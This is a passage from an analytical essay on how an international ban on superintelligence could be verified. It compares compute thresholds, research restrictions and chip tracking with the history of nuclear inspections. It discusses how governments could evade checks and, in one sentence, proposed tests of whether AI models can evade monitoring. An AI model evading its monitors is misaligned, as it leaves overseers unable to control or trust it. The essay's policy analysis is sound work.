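Some evidence suggests that small, secret projects would gain less than these rates imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 and surveyed the literature on others. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold saving in compute, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Their summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as compute increases.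 Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also worked at a small scale, training models on combinations of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7, which together come to less than twofold a year.

That is only partly good news for a treaty. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, so someone cheating with 16 chips could do much larger runs. If most of the saving comes from data, anyone who obtains a good dataset gets most of the benefit without understanding how it was made.

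### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included models that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家. Many of the company's models would therefore fall below a compute threshold that legislators had meant for the most advanced systems.

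The disclosure worried people who favour a treaty. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. He added that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because nobody knows the amount.

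MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is still far below 10²⁶, but MIRI based it on the methods of August 2025. If the computing power needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves about what 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved in August 2025. By that estimate, the limit should already be near 10²³ FLOP to give the protection MIRI intended. Efficiency may also be improving faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that a measure of OpenAI's pre-training had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Tests of the models' abilities showed no comparable jump, and researchers disagree about why.

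That measure is pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss instead of compute. A limit on loss would remain effective as methods improved, because better methods also lower the loss. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text so badly that its loss would stay within the limit.

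Loss also misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and training rewards success, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of ability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the models themselves do. Together, these would describe the danger better than a count of operations, but most of them can only be measured once the model exists.

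### Which research the draft restricts

A limit on compute lasts much longer if methods stop improving, but even an imperfect research ban would be useful. If a ban reduced the annual saving in compute from threefold to 1.3-fold, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still take more than 10²⁴ for about 17 years instead of four.

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
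- training spread over many sites, or designed to stay under the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The draft treaty also covers approaches other than today's machine learning if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. A research division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, which would let researchers continue under monitoring, or prohibited. No member state could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. For larger training runs, the draft bans any technique that is not on an approved list.

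The exception for specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, covers only work that does not advance general abilities, and it is hard to apply. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation. A regulator might well have allowed that project as a specific application, yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold. The division could restrict such a method once somebody noticed its importance, but by then thousands of people might have read about it.

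The plan depends heavily on how few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models, ranging from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. Allowing for companies that publish no lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

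A government could keep track of 5,000 AI researchers, and could also pay them to work on something else. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Paying the AI researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which is cheap if the danger is anything like what MIRI believes.

But the count leaves out AI systems that do research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but argues that the true share is below half. Either way, interviews with 5,000 people would no longer reveal who or what was doing the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. They added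 that monitoring would get harder if governments let models improve before acting, and governments have since let them improve.

Tadepalli's argument suggests that a government could ration compute instead of restricting ideas, since both human and AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, the cut would slow progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same. The cap would therefore slow progress substantially without stopping it, and it would be far easier to defend than a ban on publishing.

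### Secret by default

Scher and colleagues take their main precedent from nuclear law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel "restricted data" unless officials released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Officials at the Department of Energy still decide which of this information people may publish.

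Secrecy began earlier, when American physicists agreed in 1940 to stop publishing on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. Moscow learned more from spies inside the Manhattan Project. If AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, this would reveal less, because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret. But those methods could still leak if rivals hired the companies' staff.

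American courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. A federal judge blocked the article in March, reasoning that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. In September a local newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

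The case weakens the argument for banning AI papers. The government won in court, but the secret came out within six months because an amateur had also worked it out. No new state is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article, mainly because building one also requires plutonium, enriched uranium and a great deal of engineering. Someone who reads about a better training method needs only chips to use it. Secrecy about methods might slow development while governments controlled the chips, but it could hardly replace that control.

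Scientists have also restricted their own research. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Public funders then made similar rules a condition of their grants, and relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with funding and publication. But private companies pay for most of the important work in AI, so the threat of losing a grant would mainly affect universities.

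The closest modern parallel concerns mirror life. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and few natural predators could digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe. They asked funders not to support efforts to create them, but did not object to mirror-image molecules for use as drugs.

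Like MIRI, the scientists are asking people to give up research before anyone has been hurt. Their request was much easier to make because they could name the organism they feared, they thought it was probably at least a decade away, and no company's share price depended on building it. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

### The case against restricting research

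An obvious objection is that restricting research limits freedom of inquiry. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary. Their categories are narrow as written, but the research division could change them, subject to a veto by Washington or Beijing, and a scientist's legal project might become prohibited. In the United States, a treaty would not remove the free speech problem, because according to the main opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. Congress would have a stronger legal case for restricting experiments that use large amounts of compute than for punishing somebody for writing down an equation.

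Limits on research would also hamper work on safety, which is hard to separate from work on capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, published a way to train AI from people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT, which did much to start the present race. Because the technique advanced both safety and capability, a regulator might have either encouraged it or banned it.

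MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying existing models, and would allow exceptions for safety tests. Much useful work, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers, can be done on those models. The approved list is a bigger obstacle, because a fundamentally safer way of training would be new, so its inventors would need permission to test it above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they don't expect safety research to succeed quickly under any rules. People who think it is close to succeeding have good reason to object.

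Someone may also find a method that needs very little compute. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, which means that far more efficient learning is physically possible. Scher and colleagues use the same comparison to argue that research must stop, and they concede that their agreement would not withstand such a discovery. Restricting research makes the discovery less likely, since fewer people would be looking and none could publish. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could still look in secret, and neither chip counts nor compute limits would reveal them.

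## How nuclear agreements are checked, and how well it has worked

A government that gives up superintelligence will want to know whether its rivals have done the same. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years. They have an excellent record at declared sites but a much patchier one at finding hidden ones.

### Counting the material

Under the standard safeguards agreement that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign with the IAEA, a state without nuclear weapons first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and some waste sites. It also submits the layout of each plant, which inspectors check during and after construction. The operator then records how much nuclear material comes in, goes out and remains.

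Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. Much of the work is simple, as Baker describes it. Inspectors count cans, tip them to test their weight, scan them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors combine quick, rough checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few, because a state could steal a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Suppose a state wants to steal 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 1,000 cans that hold 2 kilograms each. If it empties four cans, inspectors who check 22 at random have only about a 9% chance of finding an empty one. They would need to check about 440 for a 90% chance, so they need a quick, rough method. If the state instead takes 80 grams from each of 100 cans, a rough check might miss the loss, but precise measurements of 22 random cans would have a 90% chance of finding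 one that was short. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection.

Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded nothing unusual, the last count is still valid and inspectors don't have to repeat it.

The IAEA bases its timetable on how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" before the state could build one.

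| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Critics consider these goals too lax. Some think a bomb could be made with as little as an eighth of the listed amount, and modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than the people who set the timetable expected.

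When the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain and may count again, sometimes with the production line shut down. It can also request a special inspection. In theory, its board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof that the state is making a bomb, if inspectors could not verify that it was complying. Baker sums up this principle as "guilty until verified innocent". In practice, the board usually waits for clear evidence of a serious violation.

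The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, which is very little for a system that covers most of the world. No state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under IAEA safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built separate, undeclared facilities instead.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared its reactors and let inspectors visit them. During the 1980s it also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors were checking. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but American-led bombing happened to destroy equipment the plan required.

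Other governments learned how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with far wider powers. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, and most experts thought it was obsolete.

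The earlier inspectors had done roughly what their agreements required. Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators had left such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to notice a secret plant, which the agencies failed to do in Iraq. They also doubted that many states could build one, and thought no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, once said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". After Iraq, the agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material that shouldn't be there.

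In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. Those that sign must also report their uranium mines, their centrifuge workshops and any nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with a day's notice, or sometimes two hours. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, but a state that cannot give access may offer another way to answer their questions.

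By 2021 the Additional Protocol was in force in 132 states that had the standard agreement, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any undeclared material or activities. Showing that a country has no secret plant is much harder than counting the containers of nuclear material in a known one.

### Who tells the inspectors where to look

Inspectors who can go almost anywhere still need to know where to look. Baker finds four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after its defeat. The IAEA also studies satellite images and public documents, but it has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

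Inspectors are useful even when a country's spies already know about a site, because other governments have little reason to trust an accusation from a rival's spies. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors in the country reported that they had found no evidence of this, and they were right.

Declarations are useful even when a state lies in them, because a detailed lie is easier to check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. The IAEA later concluded that a Syrian building Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor.

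### Missiles and test explosions

American and Soviet negotiators faced a different problem, because their agreements allowed both countries to have the weapons and limited only the number or type. The SALT agreements of 1972 relied on satellites because Moscow thought inspectors would be spies. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START (2010), inspectors were allowed between 10 and 28 visits a year, depending on the treaty, to check the other side's list of missiles. They mostly counted things and measured them with tape measures. At a few missile factories, 30 foreign monitors lived outside the gates and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile.

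Several of these methods gave inspectors the fact they needed and little else. On New START inspections, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

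The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, which helped show how many warheads a new type could carry. START I banned encrypting most of it. By 2010 American negotiators no longer needed telemetry to check compliance, but New START included some anyway because certain senators insisted.

To check test bans, an international network of about 300 stations uses four kinds of sensor. Three detect waves in the ground, the ocean and the air, and the fourth collects radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reached different stations, and can trace the particles by running a wind model backwards. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came into force, inspectors could also visit a suspicious site, but 30 of the 51 members of its executive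 council would have to agree first.

### The record

Baker concludes that the strongest widely used verification system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system is the standard agreement together with the Additional Protocol. For arms limits, it is the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and for test bans, it is the sensor network.

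Earlier systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while only the standard agreement applied, and the IAEA missed them. It also missed weapons-related work in Yugoslavia and South Korea. None of these states is known to have finished a bomb. North Korea finished one, but only after announcing that it had left the treaty. In 1979, before the test-ban network existed, an American satellite recorded a flash near South Africa, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test.

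The most serious known violation of the missile treaties was Russia's. The United States accused it in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after development had begun. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing. American officials said in 2018 that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of them. By comparison, the two sides had destroyed over 2,600 missiles under the treaty. Baker tentatively calls the monitoring adequate, which seems fair. A five-year delay in detecting a banned superintelligence would be much more dangerous, because a single one might be enough to cause human extinction.

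### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable in battle and worried that poorer states might copy an American programme. Nixon then supported a British proposal for a treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. It provided for no inspectors or agency. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

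The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and soon expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The programme was exposed mainly by people who had worked on it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

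Inspectors might not have prevented this, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a careful operator can clean it before they arrive. But when British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that their hosts could not convincingly explain, including a chamber for testing explosives.

Regular visits to American laboratories might also have removed one of the programme's justifications. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing too. Nixon had told the truth, but Moscow had no good way to confirm it. Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats and expose honest companies' secrets.

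### Where inspections stand in late 2026

Nuclear verification is in its worst state for decades, mainly because governments have stopped cooperating with it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

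Iran also has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's last estimate. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to verify it for seventeen months (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

Inspections had partly recovered after the first war. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) announced that its inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In September, the UK, France, Germany and the United States complained in a joint statement that Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the latest reporting period (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Later that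 month inspectors spent four days at the Bushehr power station, but the bombed sites remained closed.

After putting off the decision at five meetings, the board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against and could veto any sanctions.

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. That is a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide, but the fear is reasonable, because a list of declared sites can also be used to choose bombing targets. States asked to disclose their largest data centres may well have the same fear after the bombing of Isfahan.

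Syria has moved in the opposite direction. In a British statement to the IAEA's board, Farrey (2026) praises the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's for helping to resolve safeguards questions that had been open for fifteen years.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. There was reportedly an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, talks on a replacement had not begun (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control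 Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That statement sets no limits and gives inspectors nothing to check. Washington and Moscow again rely on satellites to watch each other's missiles, as in 1972, but no treaty now limits them.

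The test ban has not come into force either. It needs ratification by 44 specific countries. Eight of them had not ratified it when Baker wrote, and Russia withdrew its ratification later in 2023.

### What Baker's lessons are worth

Baker's main advice for AI is to start small and early. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and began searching seriously for undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered. In the IAEA's early years, governments would have considered a surprise inspection an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Missile inspections also expanded one treaty at a time. A modest inspection scheme for AI chips could get companies and governments used to inspections.

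He also recommends writing agreements that are easy to strengthen. After 1991, the IAEA could introduce some new techniques quickly because its existing agreements allowed them, but the Additional Protocol needed each state's consent, and many states still don't have one.

This is sensible advice, but the nuclear system took about thirty years to develop, and governments closed its largest gap only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. They discovered the gap because Iraq had started a war and lost it. An AI treaty may not have thirty years to develop, and there may be no near miss that everyone survives. Its drafters would do better to let inspectors look for undeclared facilities from the beginning, even if that makes countries less willing to sign.

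The record of "no known major failure" also rests on few cases. Baker finds one state, Iran, that did suspicious nuclear work under the Additional Protocol, and one serious accusation, against Russia, of secret cheating under the inspected missile treaties. In both cases other governments or the IAEA found out. But a system that caught half of all cheats would catch both a quarter of the time. The states that accept the strictest inspections may also have the least to hide.

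The record omits any cheating that nobody has discovered. Baker doubts there is much of it, because a state that builds a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. Israel and South Africa are partial exceptions. The argument is weaker for AI, because a government close to building a superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep the work secret until it was finished.

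Fujimoto and Benz also note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as a weight or a neutron count, that experts from either side can repeat. They say no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous, and methods for reading a model's internal workings don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

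## How an AI ban could be checked

Inspectors checking a ban on superintelligence would spend most of their time on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, somebody must be monitoring them. Governments would therefore have to prevent misuse of known chips, monitor every new chip, and find the chips that are already hidden.

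A cheat needs only one of these efforts to fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, 2025) points out that a rational cheat will target the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at known data centres but find only 20% of hidden data centres. A government planning a secret project would put its chips in a hidden one, where its chance of getting caught would be 20%.

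Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty and a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*. The Oxford report is one of the broader ones, covering inspectors, cameras, devices on and around the chips, factory inspections, satellites and whistleblowers. Overall, the proposals offer much more for monitoring known chips than for finding hidden ones.

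### Monitoring known chips

MIRI's draft would require every cluster above its 16-chip limit to be moved into a declared building. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would have continuous access, helped by tamper-proof cameras. Other industries already have on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that two government inspectors work permanently at each American nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector on site.

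An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are doing. Meters on the power supply and the network cables would help, because training a model produces long periods of high, steady power use and heavy traffic between chips. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy.

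Software with 95% accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a country's data centres run 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 harmless jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. The 95% figure was also measured in data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool anyone.

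Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do by requiring slow connections between them. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model did, so a company with slow connections could still serve its customers but not train anything large. This may not work for long, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

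Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved system software. Some also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. A government could use it to test a company's model without getting a copy, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat the current versions, and Ansari notes that they don't yet cover jobs spread across many chips, which include all large training runs.

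### Rerunning part of the work

The most ingenious proposal comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). It would let inspectors check a training run months after it finished:

1. At random moments, each chip saves the part of the model it is holding and stores a short digital fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals.
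3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer for the record that explains each one.
4. They rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the recorded data really turns one saved copy into the next.

Inspectors can keep this affordable by rerunning only a random sample of stretches. If a developer had faked 5% of the stretches, rerunning 45 chosen at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of picking at least one fake. For a run divided into 1,000 stretches, that adds 4.5% to the computing bill. Shavit thinks companies would accept a 1% overhead far more easily than a 20% one.

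The same logic applies to choosing which chips to inspect. If an illegal run used a share *q* of all chips, the chance that *n* random inspections would miss every one of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a run uses 10,000 of a million chips, *q* is 1%, and 230 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

Shavit used a fuller version of this formula to estimate the size of a global inspectorate. Finding any illegal run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had at the time. But Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, and there are now about twice as many. MIRI's limit is also ten times lower, and smaller runs are harder to catch. With both changes, the formula gives about 4,700 inspectors, if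 Shavit's other assumptions hold.

The method isn't ready. Tiny variations in the hardware mean that two identical runs never give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to accept a near match. Researchers have produced false records that fooled early versions of the test, and nobody has yet proved any version secure. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should leave fingerprints. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt.

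### What works today

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for those that matter most to a treaty.

| Mechanism | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which chips are there and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough checks |
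| Software that classifies jobs | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
| Proof of what a run did | Whether the developer's record is true | Needs research |
| Operation counters on chips | How much compute a run used | Needs research |
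| Joint approval by code | Whether several governments authorised a run | Speculative |

The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are mostly the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of at least 400 in that time. Checks on chips may therefore achieve little if governments wait until the mechanisms are perfect.

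Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this part of the problem to be solvable, because inspectors can have chips switched off if they can't tell what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft treaty requires such chips to be switched off. This is a convincing answer to the security problem, but a great many chips might have to sit idle in the first years of a treaty. The draft also allows inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Some concession like this is probably unavoidable, but a government that wanted to cheat would be most likely to do so at those sites.

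The counterpart in nuclear control is the inspection of declared plants, where inspectors have their best record. They have the advantage of checking a quantity, such as whether eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, while counting or weighing chips does not show what they are computing. If a chip is switched off, however, a seal on it works as well as a seal on a can of uranium.

Ansari borrows another idea from the IAEA. Chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but doing that to thousands would be too slow. The bigger worry is a secret weakness built in at the factory. Chinese inspectors would have to trust American-designed chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of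 the chips' security parts so that each side can look for hidden flaws. Someone would still have to confirm that the finished chips match the designs, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to monitor because most depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Scher and colleagues think only two or three factories can run the TSMC process that makes most AI chips.

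Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would start in the factories that make the processors and memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were in a declared data centre. Shavit would give each chip a permanent number and enter its owner in an international directory. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last company to hold it would be responsible. After a chip arrived, an owner who wanted to move it would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

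A register shows where a chip ought to be, and timing the chip's replies can show whether it is there. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes to arrive. The signal has to travel both ways, and it can't go faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

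If the tracking failed, governments could stop chip production. MIRI's draft would halt any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility, think this could be done because there are few factories. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. A halt at TSMC would be a disaster for Taiwan's economy, and Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

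The bottlenecks may not last, because China is building its own supply chain, though experts disagree about how far behind it is. Ansari warns that the mechanisms that will take longest to develop depend on a concentration of manufacturing that may be gone by the time they are ready. This matters a great deal if the plan is to impose controls on China from outside, but less if China is part of the treaty, since inspectors could then work in Chinese factories too.

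### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into the country, a tenfold range that shows how poorly the chips were tracked.

Ansari quotes a more favourable assessment, that the controls have been "mostly successful". Both assessments could be right. Even a million chips would be only about 5% of the world's present stock, which is tolerable if the aim is to keep China's industry behind. A ban on superintelligence must meet a stricter standard, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s working together could reach its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

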